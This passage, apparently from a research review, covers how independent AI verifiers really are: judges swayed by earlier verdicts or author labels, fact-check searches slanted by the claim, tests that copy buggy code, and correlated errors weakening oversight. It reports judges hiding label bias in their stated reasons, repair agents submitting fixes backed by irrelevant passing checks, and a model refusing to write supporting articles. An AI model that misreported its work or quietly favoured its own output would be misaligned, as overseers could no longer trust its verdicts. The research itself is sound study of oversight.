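The researchers argue for calibrating judges instead of hiding earlier verdicts from them. A calibrated judge would read the earlier verdict but follow it only if its own investigation supported it. Their best evidence is that some notes giving an earlier verdict led to better work. In one case, an agent had claimed a film was on a director's published list of favourites, but the website blocked the judge from reading the list. Without a note, the judge assumed the claim was plausible. When told in a note that the run had failed, it found an archived copy of the list and saw that the film wasn't there.

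About a third of the helpful changes involved a new check like this. In another 29 per cent, the judge followed a note that happened to be right, and in the remaining 38 per cent it reconsidered evidence it already had.

Whether a note improves the final verdict depends on how often the note is right when it disagrees with the judge's own verdict. Let h be the share of wrong verdicts that a true note corrects, and g the share of right verdicts that a false note overturns. Showing the note raises accuracy if the note is right in more than g / (g + h) of the disagreements. The totals in the first table of judges' results give a threshold of about 25 per cent for Sonnet, 34 for Qwen, 37 for Opus and 41 for GPT-OSS. An expert who had examined the run would probably exceed these thresholds, but an outdated label or a score for a previous draft might not.

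There is a reasonable case for showing a judge an expert's reliable note when the aim is the most accurate single verdict. But that verdict then depends partly on the note, so its agreement with the expert is weak evidence that the expert was right. If the aim is to check the expert, the judge has to reach its verdict before it sees the note. The same applies to human reviewers, who also defer to earlier examiners. Calibration would improve verdicts reached with the note, but none of the four remedies achieved it. Leaving out an irrelevant score or an old label, however, requires no new technique.

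### Knowing who wrote the answer

Telling a judge who produced a piece of work can suggest a verdict on it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models judged sets of story elements chosen from a fixed list, so the sets did not differ in writing style. The models scored a set 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when the prompt credited it to another language model. The actual source of the selection made no difference. With research proposals, the label shifted the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and it raised novelty scores and lowered feasibility scores.

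Even a filename can affect a judge's score. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing in four documents under filenames that named different authors. The average effects were mostly between 0.1 and 0.2 points out of 10, but they were larger and less predictable for single documents. Claude's score for one document varied by as much as 0.85 points depending on the name. Averaging over many documents would hide most of this variation, but would not remove it from any one document's score.

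A judge's explanation is unlikely to reveal the influence of such labels. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six older models to choose between two answers with invented labels. The models tended to favour answers credited to an expert over those credited to an unspecified human, and answers credited to a human over those credited to a language model, but they almost never mentioned this in their reasons. When the labels gave dates instead, GPT-4o chose an explanation 30 percentage points more often when it was marked as new than as old, and never mentioned the date.

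Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, propose making a judge commit to a score before it learns which model wrote the answer. Their evidence of bias is weak because it comes from 58 questions and many separate comparisons, some of which would look significant by chance.

Hiding names does not always stop a judge from favouring its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to doctors' questions without knowing who had written them. Each judge still placed its own model's answers 1.22 positions higher on average than the other judges did. Revealing the names reduced this preference by about 0.09 positions, so the judges were responding mostly to something in the answers themselves, which hiding names does not remove.

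## How does the answer under test shape the evidence that is gathered?

Many of the judges described so far worked only from the text they were given, but other verifiers have to gather evidence. A fact-checking system searches for sources, and a coding agent writes tests. Both usually start from the candidate answer, so the answer can influence what evidence they find, even if they weigh that evidence fairly afterwards.

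### Where a claim enters a fact-check

Suppose a model writes a biography of Ada Holm, a fictional bridge engineer, and says she was born in 1846. An automatic fact-check of the biography usually has four steps.

| Step | What the candidate answer contributes | Does the step need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Split the answer into claims | The list of things to check, such as "Ada Holm was born in 1846" | Yes, though the list can't show what the answer left out |
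| Write search queries | Often the whole claim, including the year | Only the name and the subject |
| Retrieve and rank documents | Words to match, and sometimes the claim as the standard of relevance | No, the question is enough |
| Decide | The claim to compare with the documents | Yes, but only once the verifier has found a date |

*When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (Deka and Singh, 2026) tests a system in which the claim being checked influences the choice of evidence twice before the verdict. The system rewrites a medical claim as a query for PubMed, a database of research abstracts, and a ranking model then scores each abstract against the claim.

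Checking a birth year shows how this can do harm. Suppose ten web pages mention an Ada Holm. Seven correctly give her birth year as 1864, two swap the last two digits and give 1846, and one is about a different Ada Holm, who was born in 1846. The verifier reads only the top three results.

If the query is "Ada Holm was born in 1846", a search engine that favours pages with matching words may put the three pages containing "1846" at the top. The verifier then finds three pages that agree with the claim and none that contradict it. The query "When was Ada Holm born?" contains no year to match. If the ranking does not depend on the year a page gives, the top three results include at least one page with 1864 in 99 per cent of cases, and at least two in 82 per cent.

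The open query also passes the swap test for independence, because changing the candidate answer to 1850 would change the results of the first query but not those of the open one. Most claims can be turned into open queries by removing the part in doubt. For example, "The bridge collapsed because of rust" becomes "Why did the bridge collapse?" This is similar to having a model answer verification questions without access to its draft.

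Real search engines also match on meaning, so the effect will often be weaker than in this example. Repeating the claim in a query can also help find pages that correct a common mistake, because such pages usually quote the mistake.

Including a candidate answer in the search query may be the only practical approach when a question has many right answers. *Inter-Passage Verification for Multi-evidence Multi-answer QA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for questions such as who has worked at both the Curtis Institute of Music and the Juilliard School. The system collects possible names, then searches with a question about each one, such as "Was [name] employed at the Juilliard School?" An open search for Juilliard staff might never find a particular name.

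With a small Llama model reading the passages, this check raised the share of returned answers that were right from 10 to 31 per cent on one benchmark, but the share of all right answers that the system found fell from 70 to 60 per cent. The check was compared only with having no check, so the result doesn't show that these queries work better than open ones. The design limits the candidate's influence because the second search covers only 1,000 passages that the system had retrieved with the original question. But the verifier also receives the passage that first suggested the name, which adds little new evidence.

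### When five pages are one source

One of the two pages with swapped digits may have copied the mistake from the other. A copy adds no evidence, and neither does a judge with a fixed blind spot when it repeats its verdict. If one page giving 1846 raises the odds that the date is right from even to 4 to 1, four copies of that page leave the odds at 4 to 1, while four more pages researched independently would raise them to 1,024 to 1.

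Using a false claim as the search query favors pages that copied the same error, because they tend to repeat its wording. A page published after the candidate answer may even have copied that answer.

AI-written pages are harder to recognise as copies. Two models can learn the same wrong date from one encyclopedia entry and state it in different words, so a filter for duplicate text would keep both pages. If one of those models also wrote the candidate answer, the page and the answer share an error, and their agreement is little evidence that the date is right.

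A model can also make up a source. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B to write a passage supporting the claim that Sean Connery had refused to appear in an Apple commercial. The passage cited a 2008 biography of Steve Jobs by Walter Isaacson, whose biography came out in 2011. They used such passages only to search for real documents, but this one would look like a source if it appeared on a website.

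A verifier should count a fact's original sources rather than the pages that repeat it. For Ada Holm, a parish register and a newspaper notice from 1864 would be stronger evidence than any number of biographies that cite one another. Publication dates also help, because a page can't have copied from a later one.

### Does a slanted search change the verdict?

In their main experiment, Bakke and Heggelund adapted HerO, a fact-checking system that has a language model write an imaginary article about a claim and then looks for real documents that resemble it. For each of 500 claims, they asked the model for supporting, refuting and balanced articles, then ran the rest of the system separately for each version.

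The slant changed which documents the system retrieved. The researchers measured the overlap between two versions as the number of documents found by both, divided by the number found by at least one. It ranged from 0.42, between the supporting and refuting versions, to 0.56, between the refuting and balanced ones. So about half of the documents in each comparison appeared in only one version. If the two lists were equally long, between 28 and 41 per cent of each list was missing from the other.

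Changing the prompt had little effect on the verdicts. Compared with HerO's ordinary prompt, asking for support raised the share of claims judged "supported" by 4 percentage points and lowered the share judged "refuted" by the same amount. The other two prompts changed no category by more than 0.8 points.

One possible reason is that the most relevant documents were the same each time. In one case the researchers traced through the system, the top three pieces of evidence were nearly identical under every prompt, and the differences came lower in the ranking. The documents also came from a collection prepared for fact-checking research, where good evidence is probably easier to find than on the open web.

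The verdicts were stable even though the system used its evidence. When Llama judged the claims from memory, it answered "not enough evidence" for 235 of the 500, compared with 12 when it had documents. Deka and Singh also found that verdicts depended on the evidence supplied, in a test of 1,752 medical claims. They scored verdicts from 0 to 1, giving equal weight to each category of claim (supported, contradicted or left open by the evidence). Language models that returned only a verdict scored 0.33 without evidence, 0.34 with abstracts from PubMed and 0.65 with the reference evidence supplied with the claims. Scores for smaller models trained for the task fell from 0.55 to 0.39 when they received the abstracts. When the researchers knew which article a claim came from, that article appeared in the top ten search results only 22 per cent of the time.

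The small shifts in Bakke and Heggelund's experiment are also net totals, which can hide changes that cancel out. The claim they traced, about a politician's link to hospice fraud, went from "not enough evidence" under the ordinary prompt to "conflicting evidence" under the supporting one, yet neither category's total changed between the prompts. Assuming this claim was one of the 500, at least one other must have moved out of "conflicting evidence" to balance it. The researchers did not report how many individual verdicts changed.

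More importantly, every version of the search started from the claim. The experiment compared searches with different slants, but it didn't compare them with an open search. The results are good evidence that a fact-checker can tolerate a lopsided set of documents when the important ones are easy to find. We can infer much less from them about a case like Ada Holm's, where the wrong year determines which pages come first.

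The experiment also revealed an unintended bias. Llama refused to write at least one supporting article for 94 of the 500 claims, including the claim that 5G causes COVID-19, but it almost never refused to write a refuting one. A system that uses such articles to search will look less thoroughly for evidence in favour of claims that its model refuses to support, and some of those claims may be true.

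### What the verifier believed before the search

Whether a verifier uses good evidence depends partly on how it would judge the claim without it. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PAVE (Prior-Aware Verifier Evaluation) to measure this effect. The researchers first asked seven models to judge each claim several times with no evidence. A model counted as confident if it gave the same verdict every time, and as uncertain otherwise. Combining confidence with whether the verdict was right gave four starting states.

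They then gave the models evidence that contradicted their answers. Models that had been wrong received accurate evidence, and models that had been right received evidence that GPT-4o had altered to be false.

| Model | Confident and right: stayed right despite false evidence | Confident and wrong: corrected by accurate evidence | Uncertain and wrong: corrected by accurate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
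| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 41% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 44% | 60% |
| Phi-4 | 49% | 43% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 30% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 26% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 25% | 58% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30% | 31% | 40% |

When they started out confident and wrong, all the models stayed wrong more than half the time, even when given accurate evidence. (Mistral was rarely confident, so its first two figures are based on few claims.) So if a model checks its own answer, a good search is least likely to fix the errors the model is most confident about.

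The models did sometimes give up confident verdicts, however. Llama 3 8B abandoned 70 per cent of its right ones when the evidence was false, but only 31 per cent of its wrong ones when the evidence was accurate. The false evidence may have been easier to follow, because GPT-4o wrote it to contradict the original, while real evidence often has to be interpreted. A model's accuracy without evidence was a poor guide to how well it handled conflicting evidence. Qwen3-32B was right on 88 per cent of claims from memory, but on only 45 per cent after it was shown false evidence against its right verdicts.

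Some models accepted evidence more readily when they had no settled answer from training. On claims about events after its training, Llama 3 8B corrected 95 per cent of its confident wrong verdicts. But all of these claims were true, so a model that labelled every claim true when given a document would also have done well. Gemini and Phi-4 corrected fewer of their errors on new events than on older ones.

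Sun and colleagues also tested a method that automatically chooses between the model's memory and the evidence. It queries the model several times with the evidence and several times without it, then compares how stable the verdicts are in each case. When half the evidence was true and half was false, six models using this method were right between 57 and 63 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

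### Tests that copy the program

Software tests can copy the candidate's mistakes even more directly. A test consists of an input and an expected result. Suppose a railway's rules say that children under 16 travel at half fare, but the program gives half fare to anyone aged 16 or under. A tester who works from the rules expects a 16-year-old to pay full fare, so the test fails and exposes the bug. A tester who works from the program expects a 16-year-old to pay half fare, so the test passes and will fail only when someone corrects the program.

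Language models often write tests of the second kind because the program is the most detailed description they have of what should happen. In an early experiment, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, 2024) gave 11 models descriptions of programming tasks along with correct or incorrect code. On a set of short Python problems, 80 per cent of the tests were right when the models were given correct code and 57 per cent when they were given incorrect code. On 41 real-world examples, the share of bugs the tests detected fell from 13.5 to 7.1 per cent.

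Huang and colleagues also treated every test that passed on the faulty code as a sign that the code had misled the model. This overcounts misled tests, because a faulty program behaves correctly on most inputs. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, used a stricter measure. They took 318 Java methods with real bugs, each paired with its later correction, and ran every generated test on both versions. A test that passed only on the buggy version expected the buggy behaviour, and a test that passed only on the corrected version revealed the bug. More than 90 per cent of the tests that passed on the buggy code also passed on the corrected code, so they neither expected the buggy behaviour nor revealed the bug.

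When 11 models wrote tests from the buggy code, 3.8 per cent of the tests asserted the buggy behaviour as correct and 3.0 per cent revealed the bug. With the corrected code, 0.5 per cent asserted the buggy behaviour and 8.5 per cent revealed the bug. Real testers don't have the corrected code, so the researchers also tried inputs that a tester could have. For some of these inputs, a model first read the buggy method and wrote a short description of what it was meant to do.

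| What the model saw when writing tests | Tests asserting the bug | Tests revealing the bug | Methods with a revealed bug, of 318 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 3.8% | 3.0% | 45 |
| Buggy code, with an instruction to look for errors first | 3.9% | 3.1% | 54 |
| Buggy code and a description | 3.8% | 3.2% | 52 |
| Only the method's name and surroundings | 1.6% | 2.5% | 55 |
| Description in place of the code | 2.7% | 4.5% | 73 |
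| Description written after looking for errors, in place of the code | 1.9% | 5.0% | 87 |

Telling the model to look for errors barely changed its tests when the code stayed in view, but helped much more when the model looked for errors first and then wrote the tests without the code. Adding a description beside the code also did little, although the same kind of description worked well on its own.

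A description based on buggy code can reveal the bug because the method's name and surroundings often show what the programmer intended. One method was supposed to put text into a web page safely but did not neutralise special characters. The model that looked for errors detected the omission, and its description led to five tests that revealed the bug. People who read the 318 descriptions written by Gemini 2.5 Pro found that 198 described the correct behaviour and 48 preserved the bug. This approach is only partly independent, because the description starts from the code and can inherit its error.

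The buggy code also affected the probabilities that the models assigned to tests. Zhao and colleagues measured these probabilities for finished tests in three open models. With DeepSeek-V3, each token of a test that asserted the buggy behaviour was on average about 10 per cent more probable when the prompt contained the buggy code than when it contained the corrected code.

Test-generation tools often add to the problem by repairing or discarding any test that fails on the current program, which removes the tests that would have exposed a fault. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured the effect on 145 past changes to three large Python projects. They inserted small faults that each project's own tests missed, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests for the changed code. Depending on the project, 8 to 17 per cent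 of the tests asserted the faulty behaviour as correct, and 2 to 5 per cent revealed the fault. The researchers kept the revealing tests to count them, but an ordinary tool would have discarded them.

Charoosaei and colleagues also followed the tests that treated faults as correct through up to 49 later changes, and 83 to 91 per cent still accepted the fault at the end. A programmer who eventually fixed the fault would see a test fail and might conclude that the fix was wrong. These faults were artificial, and the model had no separate specification to work from, so the rates may be lower in projects with good documentation.

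### Writing tests from the specification

If the program misleads the tester, an obvious remedy is to write the tests before the program. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, compared writing tests before and after the code, using five models and three sets of programming tasks. For each task, they generated ten programs and kept the faulty one that was hardest to catch. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14 per cent of the faults, compared with 25 per cent for tests written independently. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the difference.

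Even the independent tests missed three-quarters of these faults. The researchers had chosen difficult faults, and the same model may misread a specification in the same way twice. A tester can also understand the specification but fail to think of an input that would expose the fault.

*TestSuiteBench* (2026) shows this last problem clearly. It asked coding agents to write complete test suites for 165 applications from specifications alone. On average, 88 per cent of the tests were valid, meaning they passed on a correct program. But even the best agent's tests caught only 55 per cent of the deliberate faults, and four of the six agents caught fewer than 40 per cent. The same agents understood the specifications well enough to build applications that passed up to 93 per cent of the reference tests, but not well enough to write thorough tests themselves.

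The candidate can still suggest what to test. In the ticket problem, the condition "16 or under" is a good reason to try a passenger aged exactly 16, as long as the expected result comes from the railway's rules. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also separates choosing inputs from determining expected results. It keeps test inputs on which the faulty and correct programs differ, then asks a model to write the expected result from the task's description. A working programmer has no correct program to help select inputs, but can still take the expected results from the description.

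Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, varied whether and when a verifier saw the program it was testing. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services, such as a room-booking system, and wrote its own tests. The same model then acted as a verifier in a new conversation. In one condition it saw only the specification, in another it also saw the program, and in a third it wrote and froze its first tests before seeing the program and adding more. The researchers ran all the tests against 46 faults planted in correct versions of the services.

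The builder's own tests detected 85.1 per cent of the faults. The verifier detected 90.6 per cent from the specification alone, 93.7 per cent when it saw the program from the start, and 95.4 per cent when it saw the program second. Most faults were easy enough to be caught in every condition, and one of the three services showed no difference.

Seeing the program helped the tester here, but the builder's programs were correct in all 15 runs, so they contained no errors for the tests to copy. In the experiments by Zhao and Konstantinou, reading faulty code made testers do worse. Someone checking a program doesn't know in advance whether it is correct, which favours starting with the specification.

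Sion and April also left some points in one specification deliberately vague, such as whether an empty identifier was valid. The verifier flagged some of these points when it started from the specification, but never when it saw the program from the start. A program does something on every input, so a reader may not notice that nobody decided what it should do.

### Agents that write both the program and its tests

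Coding agents usually write a change, run some tests and submit the change when the tests pass. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, asked how many of those passing tests had anything to do with the bug. An agent fixing how a program formats dates in different languages might test only that the output is text, and that test would have passed before the fix too.

Xu and Wu recorded 3,730 checks in 643 attempts by the model GPT-5.6 Sol to repair 110 bugs. They re-ran each check on the original buggy program, the agent's version and the developers' correction. Of the passing checks they could compare, 46 per cent gave no evidence that the agent had fixed the bug. In 24 per cent of ordinary runs, the agent submitted its repair with no better evidence than such checks.

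Telling the agent when a check would also have passed on the buggy program reduced such submissions by 7.8 percentage points, compared with a general reminder to think about its evidence. It had no detectable effect on how many bugs the agent fixed. With a second model, the extra information had no measurable benefit over the reminder alone. Running a new test on the old program is still an easy precaution, because a test for a bug fix should fail there. A failure doesn't guarantee that the test is good, since the agent may have misunderstood the bug and written a test that fails for the wrong reason.

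A whole set of generated tests can miss that kind of misunderstanding. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an experiment on 449 tasks in which repairs had to pass tests generated by another system. Among the repairs that passed, 22 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33 per cent of GPT-4o's failed the benchmark's hidden tests.

Stricter tests don't necessarily solve this, because they can also reject good work. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) ran generated tests on correct and incorrect repairs for 619 tasks. The configuration that detected the most wrong repairs (88.6 per cent) accepted only 50.2 per cent of the correct ones. If 70 per cent of an agent's repairs were correct, about 91 per cent of those that passed such tests would be correct, but so would about 57 per cent of those that failed. An agent that acted on every failure would often change code that already worked.

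## Is a second model, or a fresh session, an independent check?

An agent that writes both a program and its tests can build the same misunderstanding into both. The obvious remedy is a different checker, which could be the same model in a new conversation, another model, or a tool that isn't a language model. These options differ in how much they share with the agent that wrote the answer.

| Verifier | What it shares with the model that wrote the answer |
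|---|---|
| Same session | The conversation, the reasoning behind the answer, and the model itself |
| New session of the same model | The model itself, with its knowledge and habits |
| Another model in the same family | Much of the training data and training method |
| A model from another family | Much of the public text that both learned from |
| A calculator, database or other non-model tool | Nothing learned, though a model may decide how to use it |

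Changing the model or the session may remove the influence of the earlier conversation, the original model's preference for its own work, or some of the gaps in its knowledge. But the new verifier is usually still exposed to the candidate answer, because it reads that answer before judging it.

### The same model in a new session

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested whether a model reviews work better without the conversation that produced it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Five errors were then planted in each piece, such as a date function that counted Saturdays as working days. The same model reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews.

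| What the reviewer had | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, the work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| New session, the work and the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, a second review after the first | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

F1 combines the other two columns into one score that is high only when both are high. All the scores are low, partly because a finding that matches no planted error may still be a real flaw. Only the new session's lead over the repeated review is statistically robust. The experiment therefore supports using a new session for a second review, but it doesn't show that a new session beats a single review in the original session.

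The paper's first version made the stronger claim that the new session beat all three alternatives and that the ranking held in every run. While preparing the second version, Song found that the new session had come first only in the first run. Its F1 was 37 per cent in that run, then 25 and 24 per cent in the next two. Song also excluded one run of the single same-session review because 92 per cent of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the results file, so Song could not confirm that they were unedited model output. The excluded run had an unusually low score, and including it would have made all three of the new session's leads significant.

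The remaining comparison is also flawed, because the model wrote its reviews in Korean in the old session and in English in the new one, and the scoring program compared both with Korean descriptions of the errors. The difference in language could have raised or lowered the new session's score.

The planted errors also limit what the experiment can show, because the model did not make them while solving a problem. A model may easily spot a planted error but be unable to recognise its own misconceptions, even in a fresh session. Tsui (2025) studied both kinds of error in *Self-Correction Bench*.

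Tsui planted the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. In one example, the question was 1 + 1 and the mistaken answer was 3. The model explained that the answer was 2 when the 3 came from the user, but ended its turn without correcting the 3 when the mistake was in its own reply.

Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot. Suppose a model reaches the right answer 80 per cent of the time when the user makes the mistake, but only 28 per cent of the time when the mistake is in its own reply. The drop is 52 points out of 80, so the blind spot is 65 per cent. It averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 open models, but was small or even negative in models trained to reason at length.

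The models had the knowledge to fix these errors, because adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent in the same session. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which rarely show writers correcting their own mistakes. Training one Llama model on 5,306 examples containing many such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent.

These models were only continuing a reply and had not been asked to review anything. An explicit request for a review may work somewhat like "Wait", which could be one reason Song's single same-session review did about as well as the new session.

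A new session helped much less with errors that the models had made on their own. When Tsui presented these errors as coming from outside, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them, so they must have had the knowledge to catch at least that many. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or had it and again failed to use it.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger reason to use a new session. The researchers asked models to write patches for real software bugs and then rate each patch's correctness from 0 to 10. The models gave the rating in the same reply as the patch, in a follow-up turn, or in a new conversation where the patch appeared in the user's message. The researchers then measured how reliably patches that passed their tests were rated above patches that failed, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing.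 Ratings scored 0.99 in the new conversation, 0.92 in the follow-up turn and 0.89 in the same reply.

The scores were lower because models raised their ratings of bad patches more than their ratings of good ones. Telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect, though Chae and colleagues did find that such a label affected ratings of story elements, so this may depend on the task. The bias depended instead on where the patch appeared in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model really had written the patch. A team that tests self-review on other people's patches will therefore probably overestimate how well self-review works.

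These results are consistent with Tsui's. A model can rate a faulty patch below a good one without knowing how to fix it. It can also score faulty patches lower and still approve them. A judge that gives every failing patch a 7 and every passing patch a 9 separates them perfectly, but it approves all of them if the pass mark is 6.

### Preference, ignorance and exposure

Researchers often call it self-preference when a judge model chooses its own wrong answer over another model's right one. The judge may favour its own style, it may lack the knowledge to tell which answer is right, or a persuasive answer may have swayed it on a problem it could have solved alone. A new judge with a different style would help with the first cause, but not necessarily with the other two.

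In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated a judge's preference for its own answers from its general difficulty with a question. In cases where the judge's own answer was wrong or worse, they replaced that answer with a similarly bad one from another model. If the judge chose the replacement just as often, then choosing its own answer was no evidence of self-preference.

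On reading-comprehension questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5 per cent of being the better one, but it gave other models' wrong answers 7.6 points more. Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers 35.3 per cent, only 6.5 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. When the researchers repeated four earlier experiments, this comparison accounted for most of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On open-ended requests, however, Gemma 2 9B still favoured its own worse answers by 22.9 points.

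The replacement often contains the same mistake as the judge's own answer, especially in multiple choice. The control may therefore remove the judge's preference for answers that share its mistake, along with the effect of ordinary uncertainty. A measure of pure self-preference should exclude both, but someone relying on the judge gets a wrong answer whether the judge favors it for being its own or for sharing its mistake.

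A team can separate the three effects by collecting wrong answers and asking the judge to solve the same questions blind, several times each:

- If the judge keeps making the same mistake blind, the problem is shared ignorance. Jin and colleagues found this in most of their medical image cases.
- If it reliably solves the question blind but accepts the wrong answer after reading it, the problem is exposure.
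- If it accepts its own wrong answers more often than other models' answers with the same mistake, it probably prefers its own wording or style.

### What a different model adds

Lu and colleagues compared how well models check their own answers, answers from models in the same family, and answers from models in other families. They tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, ranging from Sudoku to graduate-level science. Their main measure was verifier gain, which is the share of correct answers among those the checking model accepts minus the share among all the answers it checks.

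Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 questions right, and the verifier accepts 54 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. About 84 per cent of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 24 points over the solver's 60 per cent. A verifier that approves everything has a gain of zero.

Verifier gain also estimates how much a system would improve if the solver kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer. In tests of 144 solver–verifier pairs with up to ten attempts per question, it predicted the actual improvement well. It can still mislead in extreme cases. For example, if a solver always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong, and the verifier accepts every right answer and a fifth of the wrong ones, the gain is 33 points. But trying again never helps, because the solver never gets the other half right.

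Gains were generally smallest when models checked themselves and largest when they checked models from other families. Better solvers accept more of their own wrong answers and more wrong answers from models in the same family, and a simple calculation shows how this can happen.

Suppose a model makes 20 careless slips and 10 errors from misconceptions, and a later check by the same model catches every slip but no misconceptions. The check accepts 10 of the 30 wrong answers, or 33 per cent. Now suppose a better version of the model corrects 15 of the slips while solving the problems. That leaves 15 wrong answers, and the same check accepts 10 of them, or 67 per cent. The false acceptance rate has doubled even though the model is better and the check hasn't changed.

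Lu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why strong models gain little from checking themselves. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96 per cent of Qwen3's outputs and 73 per cent of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2 per cent of outputs from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. So the mistakes left in a Qwen3 answer have usually survived one check by Qwen3 already.

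A model from another family may have different misconceptions, so a strong verifier has a better chance of catching the errors that remain. But the comparison probably makes strong verifiers look somewhat better than they are, because the other families include weaker models, whose mistakes Zhou and colleagues found easier to catch.

Lu and colleagues studied similarity more directly, using a language tool to measure how alike different models' solutions were. When two models' solutions were more alike, one accepted the other's wrong answers more often, and checking across families helped less. This is a correlation, and the measure doesn't separate wording from method or content. Exposure to the candidate answer can't easily explain the pattern, because the verifier read that answer in every case.

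Verification also helped more with Sudoku, logic and mathematics than with factual questions. A verifier can check a completed Sudoku against the rules, whatever solution it would have written itself. Checking a fact from memory takes much the same knowledge as answering the question.

### How different are models from different companies?

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong options would seem right to almost anyone. But shared errors weaken a check just as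 much when they arise for this reason as when they come from shared training data.

The same researchers used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This judge had answered the questions itself and only the chosen options counted, so neither exposure to the other models' answers nor their writing style could affect the marks. The key still made less accurate models look better than they were, especially models from the judge's own company, so shared mistakes alone can bias even a blind check.

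Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a related bias when models judged written answers. Qwen2.5 72B judged 71 per cent of answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model in the same family, to be correct, and 67 per cent of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Qwen2.5 7B had been right 41 per cent of the time in multiple choice and Llama 3.1 70B 51 per cent.

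Across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The researchers measured similarity with a separate multiple-choice test, so writing style did not directly affect that measure. But models that make the same mistakes may also write alike, so style could still explain some of the higher scores. In another comparison of 130 models, more capable models made mistakes that were more alike.

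Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mixture of easier benchmarks, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.53 within a company and 0.46 between companies, where 0 means no relationship. On a harder benchmark, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38, so using models from different companies made very little difference.

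Chen also gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 per cent, about twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. The benchmark's own answers to some of the 17 may be wrong. The models may also have given different wrong answers, which a blind comparison would reveal. But where the benchmark is right, no vote among the 67 could produce the correct answer, because none of the models gave it.

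Correlated errors also reduce the value of a panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. For this panel, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.6.

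The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, almost the same as its best member at 71.8 per cent. On two related datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared "errors" may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Ambiguity is unlikely to explain the whole result, because human annotators shared fewer errors on the same questions, providing between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes by the same formula.

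Using a verifier from another model family may do little to reduce the share of false claims that both models accept. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models that judged the same fixed statements without seeing one another's answers. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

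The effect was small because joint mistakes also depend on how accurate each verifier is. If two verifiers each accept 20 per cent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they both accept the same 9.8 per cent of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 per cent. Leaving the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one verifier with one that accepts only 10 per cent of false claims reduces it to 6.3 per cent. A more accurate model from the same company can therefore be a better second verifier than a less accurate model from another company.

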